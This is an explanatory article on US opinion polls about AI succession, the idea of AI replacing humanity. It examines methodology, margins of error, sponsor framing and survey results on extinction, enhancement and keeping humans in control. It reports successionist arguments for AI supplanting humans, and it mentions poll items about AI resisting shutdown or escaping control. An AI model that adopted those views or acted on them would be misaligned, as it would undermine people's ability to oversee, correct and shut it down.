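# Polling on whether the public accepts AI replacing or surpassing humanity

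## What the polls ask about and how a poll figure is made

AI succession is the idea of AI systems replacing humanity as the beings that hold power or carry on civilisation, whether or not humans go extinct. A successionist thinks this outcome would be acceptable or good. Since 2023, pollsters, most of them in the United States, have asked the public related questions about the future people expect, human control of AI, and whether governments should forbid or delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Campaigners against superintelligence commissioned some of these polls and cite the results as evidence that the public agrees with them.

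### The successionist claim and the reply from polls

In September 2025, an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences discussed a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described the argument in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). It holds that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity may not be its best carrier. If AI could spread consciousness much further and produce forms of value that humans cannot imagine, then humans ought to let it. Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the event, told the audience that trying to preserve the species as it is would be silly. Transhumanists at the event wanted to re-engineer humanity but keep some version of it going, while posthumanists wanted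 descendants that leave humanity behind. One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept humans not surviving, since AI systems trained on human text would carry the human spirit forward.

No poll can refute that claim, because it concerns what would be good, and majorities can be wrong about that. Polls are relevant instead to who may decide. If a few companies are building something that could displace everyone, everyone has a stake, and a large majority against it gives legislators a reason to step in. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, makes this argument. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that voters reject an AI race "focused on human replacement" and calls the findings a clear mandate for policymakers. Samuel also writes that most people are "definitely not okay" with succession, though she cites no survey.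 A poll could supply the missing evidence if the pollster asked about succession itself rather than a related topic.

### Four things a poll can measure

A poll on this subject can measure whether people expect AI to displace humanity, whether they would accept that, who they think should be in charge, and which policy they want. A majority on one of these questions does not imply a majority on another.

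Questions about expectations ask respondents for a forecast. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted for FLI in autumn 2025, asked when respondents thought "Superhuman AI" would arrive, with answers running from "already exists" to "never". The answers don't show whether respondents expect AI to displace humans, since a person can expect superhuman machines and also expect them to remain tools.

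Successionists dispute whether humanity's replacement should be accepted. To measure public acceptance, a pollster has to describe humanity losing its place and ask whether respondents would mind. Bryson Gillette came close when it asked whether the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but the answers don't clearly show what respondents think of succession. Those who called extinction a poor reason may think it will never happen, and those who called it a good reason may be picturing a war or an accident and have no view about a successor that carries on civilisation.

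Questions about authority concern who should have the final say. They measure what researchers might call a human-primacy attitude, the view that humans should keep final authority over AI or that human interests should come first. In February 2026 FLI offered respondents a choice between AI that stays under human control and AI with more independence for the sake of speed and scale. In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), a joint venture of the news agency and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked how important it was for the US government to keep AI under human control. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the answers. People can want human control because today's systems make mistakes, so their support for it doesn't show what they would think of a system that no longer made them.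 Questions about authority can also concern which humans decide. Bryson Gillette asked whether scientific organisations, regulators or technology companies should determine how advanced AI develops.

Policy questions cover several kinds of rules. A permanent ban would forbid anyone from ever building superintelligence. A conditional prohibition would last until developers met stated conditions, such as proof of safety, and a pause would temporarily halt the development of advanced AI. Milder proposals would regulate AI as governments regulate medicines. People may support these measures for reasons unrelated to succession. Bryson Gillette's own list of reasons not to build advanced AI included mass unemployment and concentrated wealth as well as loss of control. A person who dreads succession might still vote against a ban, expecting a rival country to build the technology anyway. A successionist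 could even support a conditional prohibition to reduce the risk that humanity's successor would be defective.

In Bryson Gillette's sample, 67% thought that somebody would develop superhuman AI, and 64% thought that nobody should, either ever or until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The two shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% of respondents held both views. A newspaper could truthfully report that most Americans expect superhuman AI or that most object to it under present conditions, but neither finding shows whether they could accept AI replacing humanity.

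FLI's February 2026 poll is an example of treating an answer to one question as an answer to another. FLI headed its main result with the claim that voters reject the "race to replace" approach. Respondents had chosen between two statements. Statement A called for AI that serves people and does not replace them, humans in charge, protection for children, privacy rights and company liability. Statement B, as FLI summarises it, favoured fast progress, few heavy rules, safety through engineering and testing, and markets deciding what works. We can learn something from their choice about respondents' views on authority and a lot about their views on regulation, but much less about whether they would accept AI replacing humanity, because neither statement proposed that.

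### From respondents to a percentage

Pollsters recruit a probability-based sample by random selection from the whole population. Pew Research Center, a research organisation, draws households at random from the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It sends each household a letter with an incentive and selects the adult with the next birthday. Those who agree join a standing panel, from which Pew draws a sample for each survey. According to Pew's *Methodology* (2026) for its survey of 14–20 September 2026, 5,193 of the 6,031 panel members it approached took part, a response rate of 86%. The cumulative rate, which also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, was 3%, so the final sample depends on who agreed to take part as well as on random selection.

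Members of an opt-in panel volunteer for online surveys rather than being selected at random, and the polling company weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. Because members choose to join, the company cannot calculate any given person's chance of being in the sample. The polling company Ipsos emphasises this in the *Methodology* (2026) that Pew Research Center published for Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, which recruits by random selection of addresses and lends equipment to households without internet access. Ipsos writes that random selection gives "a measurable level of accuracy and a calculable response rate", which opt-in panels cannot provide. Ipsos sells the panel and has an interest in the contrast, but the statistical point is sound. Opt-in recruitment could bias a poll about AI because people who fill in web surveys for rewards probably spend more time online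 than their neighbours do. That might make them warmer towards AI or more familiar with warnings about it, and it is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

Weighting is the usual remedy, and probability-based polls need it too. Suppose that people without a university degree make up half of a population but only 25 of 100 respondents. The pollster gives each of those 25 a weight of 2 and each of the other 75 a weight of two-thirds, so that the two groups count equally. AP-NORC weighted its July 2026 sample to match the census bureau's Current Population Survey, as well as turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election (AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology*, 2026). Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster measures and for which it has a reliable population figure. It would not correct for a difference in trust in technology, for example, between volunteers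 and other people of the same age, education and vote.

Weighting also makes a result less precise. In the example above, 25 people now account for half of the result, so a few unusual answers among them can move the total. Infocensus (2025), in the notes to a national survey, measures the loss of precision with an approximation from the statistician Leslie Kish, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. For the 100 respondents, that is 10,000 divided by 133.3, or 75, so the weighted sample is about as informative as 75 people drawn at random. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size, and they call the ratio of the actual sample size to the effective one (here 1.33) the design effect.

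The margin of error translates sample size into percentage points. For a simple random sample of *n* people of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within the margin of error of the true population figure. Pollsters normally print one margin for the whole survey, calculated for an answer that splits people evenly, where the margin is widest. Infocensus warns that this margin is a poor guide for shares close to 0% or 100%.

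FLI's February 2026 poll had 1,004 respondents. With *p* at one half, the formula gives a margin of ±3.1 points, but FLI reports ±4.7. If weighting accounts for the whole difference, the poll is as precise as a random sample of (0.98 ÷ 0.047)², or about 435 people, and the design effect is about 2.3. Weighting is the likely explanation, though FLI does not show how it calculated the margin. FLI weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and then again by how well respondents did on attention checks, some of which concerned politicians and policies that do not exist. If careless respondents counted for very little, the result depended mostly on the careful ones, which would widen the margin.

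The same arithmetic can be checked against a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026 and reported a design effect of 1.67. The simple margin for 1,320 people is ±2.7 points. Multiplying it by the square root of 1.67 gives ±3.49, and Annenberg reported ±3.48. The table compares these two polls with three others, including Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), which had exactly as many respondents as FLI's, and AP-NORC's September poll (2026). The last column is calculated from each poll's reported margin.

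| Poll | Respondents | Margin if a simple random sample | Margin reported | Random sample of equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | ±3.1 | ±4.7 | about 435 |
| Puck, July 2026 | 1,004 | ±3.1 | ±3.6 | about 740 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | ±2.7 | ±3.48 | about 790 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | ±2.1 | ±2.9 | about 1,140 |
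| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | no allowance for weighting |

Bryson Gillette weighted its sample to match the national population, but its reported margin of error is the one for a simple random sample of 2,000. The margin would be about ±2.8 points with Annenberg's design effect, and about ±3.3 with the one implied for FLI's later poll. This practice is fairly common. Napolitan News Service (2026) also reports the simple-random-sample margin, ±3.1 points for 1,000 registered voters. A wider margin can therefore mean that the pollster accounted for weighting, so ranking polls by their printed margins may be misleading.

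The extra point and a half hardly matters for the headline numbers, because 70% or 80% is a majority under either margin. It matters when somebody splits the sample. FLI reports roughly equal numbers of Trump and Harris voters, so each group is equivalent to perhaps 217 random respondents, with a margin near ±6.6 points. The margin on the gap between the two groups is about ±9.4. AP-NORC publishes its subgroup margins. In September 2026 they were ±4.7 for 669 Republicans (the same as FLI's stated margin for its entire sample), ±4.3 for 1,066 Democrats, and ±6.6 for 405 independents and others. The Republican and Democratic counts include people who lean towards the party.

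The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection. The consultancy Narrative Strategies (2026), reporting on an opt-in sample of 1,033 registered voters, told readers that a traditional margin "does not strictly apply" and offered ±3.0 as a comparable estimate. FLI prints its margin with no such warning. It says it surveyed people online over two days but not how it recruited them, though the speed and the attention checks both suggest volunteers from an online panel. Even with a random sample, the margin doesn't cover errors that come from the questionnaire, such as acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. When a campaign poll finds 80% in favour of something, who volunteered and what they were shown and asked are usually better reasons to doubt the result than chance.

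### The surveys that recur

Much of the evidence comes from five surveys. The oldest is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit that studies people's moral concern for nonhuman beings, including AI systems. It ran in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2023, so its answers can be compared over time. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for government limits on advanced AI, commissioned a YouGov poll in September 2023. The other three are the two FLI polls and the AP-NORC poll.

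| Sponsor | Dates | Sample | Mode | What respondents saw or heard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute (research nonprofit) | 2021 and 2023 | About 1,200 US adults in each main wave | Online, opt-in panels | Definitions of artificial beings and of sentience |
| AI Policy Institute (campaigns for limits on AI) | September 2023 | About 1,100 US voters | Online, YouGov's opt-in panel | — |
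| Future of Life Institute, with Bryson Gillette (campaigns against superintelligence) | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Online, reached by text message and through a panel | Descriptions of "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI", with a note that both are controversial |
| Future of Life Institute (campaigns against superintelligence) | 19–20 February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Online | Pairs of opposed statements about AI's future, to choose between |
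| AP-NORC (news agency and research organisation) | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Online and telephone, probability-based panel | Questions on the country's direction and the president's performance |

Of the five polls, only AP-NORC's has both a clearly probability-based sample and a sponsor that does not work on AI as a cause. Bryson Gillette says it selected all respondents at random, but it does not name the panel or the list of telephone numbers it used. If the panel was made up of volunteers, a random draw from it is still a sample of volunteers.

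A poll sponsored by a campaign group can still be accurate. FLI weighted its 2026 sample to the electorate, released the results question by question, and reported the wider margin of error. But the sponsor chooses the questions. FLI's poll tested the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI had endorsed along with the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. FLI then published the results on the declaration's website as support for it. The headline there used the word "Americans", but the respondents were likely voters, which excludes adults who do not vote and residents who cannot.

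What respondents read or were asked before a question, shown in the last column of the table, matters as much as who sponsored the poll. AP-NORC's respondents had been asked about the state of the country and Donald Trump. Bryson Gillette's had read that superhuman AI would outperform the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build it, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They had also read that its proponents promise enormous benefits and its critics warn of extreme risks. This briefing is fairly balanced, and there is a good case for giving one on a subject that few people have studied, but the poll's percentages describe the views of adults who had just read it.

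News coverage leaves out most of this. Pollsters publish toplines, which are the results for the whole sample, and often crosstabs, which split them by group. AP-NORC put its toplines and a methodology statement online with the AI findings. The Associated Press story on the same poll, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, gives more than a dozen figures and compares Democrats with Republicans and younger adults with older ones. It does not give the number of respondents, the dates of the interviews or a margin of error.

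## Questions about AI taking humanity's place

No known survey asks a representative sample whether AI succession would be acceptable. One may exist, but FLI, which says voters reject replacement, doesn't cite one. Claims about public opinion on succession therefore rely on answers to related questions, each of which omits something that successionists and their opponents disagree about.

### The nearest thing to a direct question

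In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, put a questionnaire online to go with his book *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 people to complete it. Tegmark asked them whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of 12 futures described in the book they preferred. One of the 12, "Descendants", is close to what successionists propose: AI systems replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and humans come to see the machines as worthy offspring.

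The survey can't show what the public would accept. Its respondents were volunteers, many of them presumably readers of the book or visitors to FLI's website, and they answered five years before ChatGPT existed. They also chose a favourite from 12 futures rather than judging each one. Someone who preferred a world without superintelligence would have given the same answer whether they found "Descendants" tolerable or horrifying.

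Other questionnaires describe AI taking power but ask only how likely it is. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked respondents to estimate, on a slider from 0% to 100%, the probability that within a decade or two radically advanced AI would overtake the world's governments and set up a form of government "not acceptable to the majority of humanity". Because the question already described this government as unacceptable to most people, respondents could not say that they would find rule by AI acceptable.

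*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers don't show whether researchers would accept that outcome, since one who dreaded it and one who welcomed it could both answer 10%. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, although someone who supports AI taking humanity's place might accept humanity losing power but object to people dying.

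One poll found more support for giving AI power than campaigners might expect. Beliefnet, a website about religion, reports that the Haskins Emerging Issues Center surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. Of these, 41% supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions, and 36% supported giving it authority over individual rights. Giving it control of the world's largest militaries drew 35% support, but that proposal was presented as a way to reduce deaths in war. The respondents were young, and the questions were about AI governing humanity, not replacing it. Even so, the results make it harder to assume that nearly everyone would refuse to let AI hold power.

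### Extinction and "replacement" as reasons not to build

The questions most often cited in place of one about AI replacing humanity come from FLI's 2025 survey. After reading the description of superhuman AI, respondents rated six possible benefits as reasons to develop it and six possible risks as reasons not to. The table gives Bryson Gillette's figures for the share who called each one a very good or somewhat good reason.

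| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | Good reason | Reason to develop it | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% | Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% | Competing with other countries | 59% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates the technology | 65% | Ending disease, aging and death | 58% |
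| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% | Enabling space exploration and colonization | 56% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% |

The ratings for the six risks are only five points apart. Respondents rated extinction about as highly as a company gaining too much power, although few people would say the two are equally bad. Some may have felt a general unease about AI and rated every risk about the same. Others may have thought some risks were much worse but had no way to show it, because two reasons can both be very good even if one is much stronger. The 66% figure therefore doesn't measure how strongly people object to extinction.

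67% called scientific progress a good reason to build superhuman AI and 66% called extinction a good reason not to, so at least 33% must have said both. These answers therefore don't show overall opposition to building the technology either. Another 23% called extinction a bad reason not to build it, but the phrase "bad reason not to" is awkward enough that some of them may have meant that extinction would be bad.

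Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents these results under a heading that says respondents cited "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons. The item in Bryson Gillette's results is "Replace human decision-making", and dropping the last two words changes what the 65% were rating. A bank that lets software approve loans has replaced human decision-making, but people still own the bank and take out the loans. Someone might object because nobody can appeal to the software or because loan officers lose their jobs, but neither reason shows what that person thinks about AI succession.

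*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) helps show how much being ruled by AI differs from being replaced by it. The paper discusses how people could surrender the setting of humanity's goals to AI, and describes successionists, who are open to a digital species replacing humanity, as one source of pressure to do so. It also describes Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion around the worship of an AI godhead. Worshippers who let such an AI choose their goals would have given up the most important human decisions, but they would still be alive, and the AI might rule for their benefit. A person could accept that arrangement and reject succession, or reject the arrangement as servitude and still think it fine for humanity to die out peacefully and leave better minds behind.

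FLI's February 2026 poll included two statements that were closer to the subject than its main question. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 72% agreed that AI development must not severely limit humanity's options or irreversibly reduce its agency over the future, 7% disagreed and 21% were not sure. Succession would normally mean a permanent loss of human agency, so this is some evidence that the public opposes it. But the statement appeared under the heading "Avoiding Concentration of Power", next to items about monopolies and government bailouts, so respondents may have been thinking about companies taking agency away from the public. Agreement was 11 points lower than for the simpler principle that humanity must remain in control of AI. More "not sure" answers account for most of that gap, perhaps because the idea was less familiar.

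The other statement was that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and "should not be designed such that they would deserve personhood". 70% of respondents agreed and 13% disagreed. An AI fit to inherit civilisation as a worthy successor would presumably deserve to count as a person, so respondents who object to building any AI that deserves personhood in effect object to the successionists' project. But the statement makes two claims, so someone who only wanted to stop companies from using an AI's legal status to escape liability could agree with it without having considered what a future AI might deserve.

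### Changing humans rather than replacing them

Transhumanists like those at the New York symposium want a future in which people might merge with machines or move their minds into computers (mind uploading), and the beings who inherit civilisation would be descended from people alive today. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% of US adults supported a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, and 72% supported one on robot-human hybrids. The survey also found that 59% opposed mind uploading.

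These majorities are about as large as the ones AIMS found for slowing AI down. If people reject even a future in which humans change themselves, it seems likely that they would also reject one in which machines take over entirely, since that is a bigger break with humanity as it is. But this may not follow, because people may dislike hybrids for reasons that don't apply to a separate population of AI systems, such as finding machinery in the body repellent or expecting only the rich to get the upgrades. Some people also favour enhancement as a way for humans to keep up with AI and avoid being replaced, so banning it could make succession more likely.

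AIMS also found that 70% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The successionist argument that Samuel described depends on AI spreading consciousness through the universe, and the ban, if enforced, would rule out such successors. However, 68% agreed that people must not cause large language models unnecessary suffering if the models develop the capacity to suffer. Many respondents apparently would rather not create such beings but would feel obliged to treat them decently if they existed.

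In Bryson Gillette's survey, 53% called expanding human capabilities and consciousness a good reason to build superhuman AI, which seems to conflict with the other survey's support for banning AI-enhanced humans. It was the least popular of the six benefits, and 23% called it a bad reason. If both surveys are accurate and opinion did not change between 2023 and 2025, at least 24% of Americans want the ban and also consider expanding human capabilities a good reason to build superhuman AI.

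Those two views may not conflict, because a person can like the idea of sharper thinking and still be repelled by a half-robot. Bryson Gillette's phrase names an attractive result without saying how anyone would achieve it, so respondents could have pictured better memory in old age or just a very good tutor. The word "consciousness" probably suggested spiritual growth more than engineering to some of them. The AIMS item described a ban on the altered humans themselves. The 53% is weak evidence that Americans would welcome a transhumanist future, although it does suggest that their opposition depends partly on how that future is described.

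### Expecting extinction and accepting it

Many polls ask whether AI will end humanity. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. Critics objected that the preceding questions had primed people by asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and quoting an open letter about "profound risks to society and humanity".

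YouGov then tested this with a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It moved the question about the letter later, dropped the one about AI overtaking human intelligence, and asked about extinction from any cause first. It also let respondents say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The total was 46% again. On a separate question, 44% said extinction by AI was at least somewhat likely.

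The second poll also asked about eight other possible causes. Nuclear weapons and world war each worried 66%, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%, all above the 46% for AI. An asteroid worried 37% and an alien invasion 25%. When YouGov asked about the end of humanity in general, before naming any cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Anyone who worries about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also worry about the human race ending, so the general figure should be the highest. YouGov attributes the reversal to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more probable than the broader event that includes it. Some of the concern about AI therefore arises when the pollster mentions AI.

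Later polls asked different questions and found larger numbers. Yahoo and YouGov interviewed 1,770 US adults in October 2025, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% gave both answers. These answers are compatible, because a machine might escape control without being more intelligent than people, but many respondents probably called each statement likely without comparing it with the others.

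In September 2026 the research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* adds these up to 63% who see at least a moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance at one in twenty could reasonably call that a moderate risk, so the total doesn't show that a majority expects extinction. The interviews also took place while warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were in the news.

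Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The table's AIMS figure comes from *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), and the 2025 YouGov figure is from FLI's article on its own survey.

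| Poll of US adults | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| AIMS, 2023 | Agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction | 48% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | Concern that AI could end the human race | 37% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Belief that AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Belief in at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
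| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

The wording changes in almost every row, and the later questions are generally easier to say yes to, which may explain the apparent rise in alarm after 2025. Concern fell by nine points between the two YouGov polls on the end of the human race, which are the closest to a repeated question.

Answers also look much less dramatic when people give a number. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two US samples for the probability that humanity would go extinct within 100 years from any cause. The median answer in both was 5%. Part of the difference comes from the time limit, since "AI will destroy humanity" has no date. Verbal scales probably account for some of the rest, because a person who can't rule something out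 may choose "somewhat" on a scale from "not at all likely" to "very likely".

None of these figures measures acceptance. Questions about concern come closer than questions about likelihood, since people are seldom concerned about things they welcome. Roughly half of YouGov's respondents were not concerned, but the poll doesn't distinguish those who thought extinction by AI improbable from those who wouldn't mind it. The phrase "destroy humanity" makes the answers even harder to interpret, because it suggests violence, and a successionist who expects AI to carry the human spirit forward might not say that humanity had been destroyed.

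### Experiments on how bad extinction would be

Psychologists have asked more directly whether human extinction would be bad. Coleman and colleagues surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. Respondents could say that extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Bad | Good | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | 69% | 6% | 25% |
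| China, 2023 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| United States, 2024 | 66% | 7% | 27% |

These samples are small and drawn from people who take surveys online. Even if they were random, their margins of error would be six to eight points. Still, about three in ten respondents did not call the end of humanity bad. Those who answered "neither" may include people who accept extinction, consider it inevitable or had never thought about it. Very few respondents called extinction good, which suggests that few people are enthusiastic about a world without humans. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports an earlier US study in which 183 people could choose only "bad" or "not bad", and 78% chose "bad".

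Most participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues said they had pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved a great deal of suffering. Successionists usually imagine something gentler. Participants rated painful extinction as worse than painless extinction, but on average they considered both bad. So a peaceful ending would probably not make extinction acceptable to most people.

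Schubert and colleagues tried to find out what people object to. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and the death of everyone as worst. The researchers then asked them whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. If only the number of deaths matters, the first difference is greater. People who choose the second difference must think extinction is uniquely bad because it also destroys humanity's whole future.

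The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the task. In one, the catastrophe struck zebras. In another, it left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third reminded participants to think about the long-term consequences. The fourth described a very long utopian future without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would eventually reach unless everyone died. The researchers tested all the versions on members of the public in Britain and the United States, but only the control and utopia versions on Oxford students and on people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. The table covers participants who ranked the outcomes as expected, and gives the share of them who then judged extinction uniquely bad.

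| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | — | — |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | — | — |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | — | — |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Without prompting, most people's objection to extinction is largely an objection to mass death. Successionists can answer that objection by promising a handover in which nobody is killed. The sterility version comes closest to this, since humanity dies out as people grow old without having children. Even there, fewer than half in either country thought that the final step to extinction was the bigger loss. But participants were comparing how bad the outcomes were, and they weren't asked what they would accept. In the sterility version, 83% of participants in Britain and 92% in the United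 States still ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best.

Opponents of succession can in turn cite the utopia version. When participants believed that humanity had a wonderful future ahead of it, large majorities in every group thought that losing this future was the worst part of extinction. A successionist could reply that AI might have that future instead. The experiment can't settle the matter, because participants read that extinction would mean "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". They had to judge the loss of human beings and the loss of everything humans had made together, whereas successionists claim that the first could happen without the second.

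The reasons participants gave in Coleman and colleagues' study suggest why the difference might matter. Those they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who die. An AI civilisation that preserved human knowledge and took over peacefully would address the worry about pain and much of the worry about progress. Whether it would address the worry about future generations depends on whether people would count AI systems as descendants, which neither study measured.

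The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, sometimes distinguished "x-risk", meaning threats to all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI, from "hx-risk", meaning threats to humans, according to *Suicidal Compassion*, a critical essay in AI Frontiers. Both sets of experiments describe human extinction without saying whether any other intelligent life survives it. Researchers could fill this gap by describing the same extinction to every participant and varying what follows. One group would read that nothing survives, another that AI systems carry on with no inner life, and another that conscious AI systems flourish and preserve human culture. If the groups gave similar answers, that would be good evidence that people object to losing humanity itself, however worthy its successor. If people found extinction much less bad when conscious AI systems survived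 it, then polls about extinction would overstate the public's opposition to succession.

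## Questions about keeping humans in charge

Polls on AI tend to find their largest majorities, often around 80%, for keeping humans in charge. The questions cover three different issues. Control is whether humans can direct AI systems and switch them off. Judgment is whether a human makes or checks decisions about people's lives. Moral rank is whether humans matter more than AI. A person could want a human judge in every court and still think that a conscious machine would matter as much as a human. Most of the polling is about control, but the successionist argument depends mainly on moral rank, because it claims that a future AI could matter enough for humans to make way for it.

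### Control over AI systems

In its February 2026 poll, the Future of Life Institute asked likely voters to choose between two visions of AI. Statement A combined AI that "serves people, and does not replace them" with goals such as child protection and privacy. Statement B described an approach in which "heavy rules are avoided" and "markets decide what works". Respondents chose Statement A by 80% to 10%.

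Voters could choose Statement A without agreeing with all of it, since they only had to prefer it to Statement B. A parent worried about chatbots might have chosen it to protect children and ignored the words about replacement. Another voter might have taken "replace" to mean losing a job. Even someone who would welcome an AI successor might have chosen it if they doubted that lightly regulated companies would build a good one. The 10% who chose Statement B aren't necessarily successionists either, because the statement is in favour of fast progress and contains nothing in favour of replacing anyone.

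FLI also asked the same voters to choose between narrower pairs of statements, which cover most of what Statement A contains.

| What the more popular statement wanted | What the other statement wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole of Statement A | The whole of Statement B | 80% to 10% |
| AI under human control | More independence for AI, for speed and scale | 77% to 11% |
| Protection for children and human relationships | AI tutors, coaches and companions without strict limits | 73% to 15% |
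| Companies responsible for harms | Accountability only for real negligence and fraud | 72% to 15% |
| No AI monopolies, and benefits shared broadly | No penalties for size, since concentration is natural | 69% to 16% |

Statement A got more support than any of the narrower statements. At least 11% of the sample chose it without choosing the statement against monopolies, so some of its supporters did not back everything in it. None of the narrower pairs covered whether AI should replace humanity, so the 80% doesn't measure opinion on replacement, and the poll can't show how many people chose Statement A because of their views on it.

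The 77% support for human control is better evidence about views on succession. In the statement these voters preferred, people decide what to delegate to AI and keep the ability to stop it. The first condition would allow a society to delegate almost everything, but the second would rule out a permanent handover, because people could no longer stop the AI. However, respondents were comparing this with giving AI more independence for the sake of speed and scale, which is a much weaker reason to give up control than the ones successionists offer.

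FLI found even more support when it asked voters to agree or disagree with single statements. 85% agreed that people should have the power and the means to understand, steer, restrict and overrule AI systems, and 83% agreed that powerful systems must have mechanisms that let human operators shut them down promptly. Fewer voters, 76%, agreed that AI systems must not be designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The lower figure may come from people who objected to only one of these four prohibitions, perhaps because they wanted AI to keep improving.

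The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports similar results from 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026. Of these, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. In addition, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in panels and weighted them by the same traits that FLI used. If people who volunteer for surveys are unusually worried about AI, both polls could overstate support for control.

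The off-switch question did not specify what the switch would be. The institute's report distinguishes three ways to control a system that is already in use. Governments could restrict access to the specialised chips that run it, for example through licensing. The developer could revoke users' access or limit what the system can do. As a last resort, someone could cut the power or the network connection at the data centre. A respondent who imagined pulling a plug might not support a government licence for every large cluster of chips. The question also mentioned no drawbacks to having a switch, and it is hard to think of a reason to oppose one without any.

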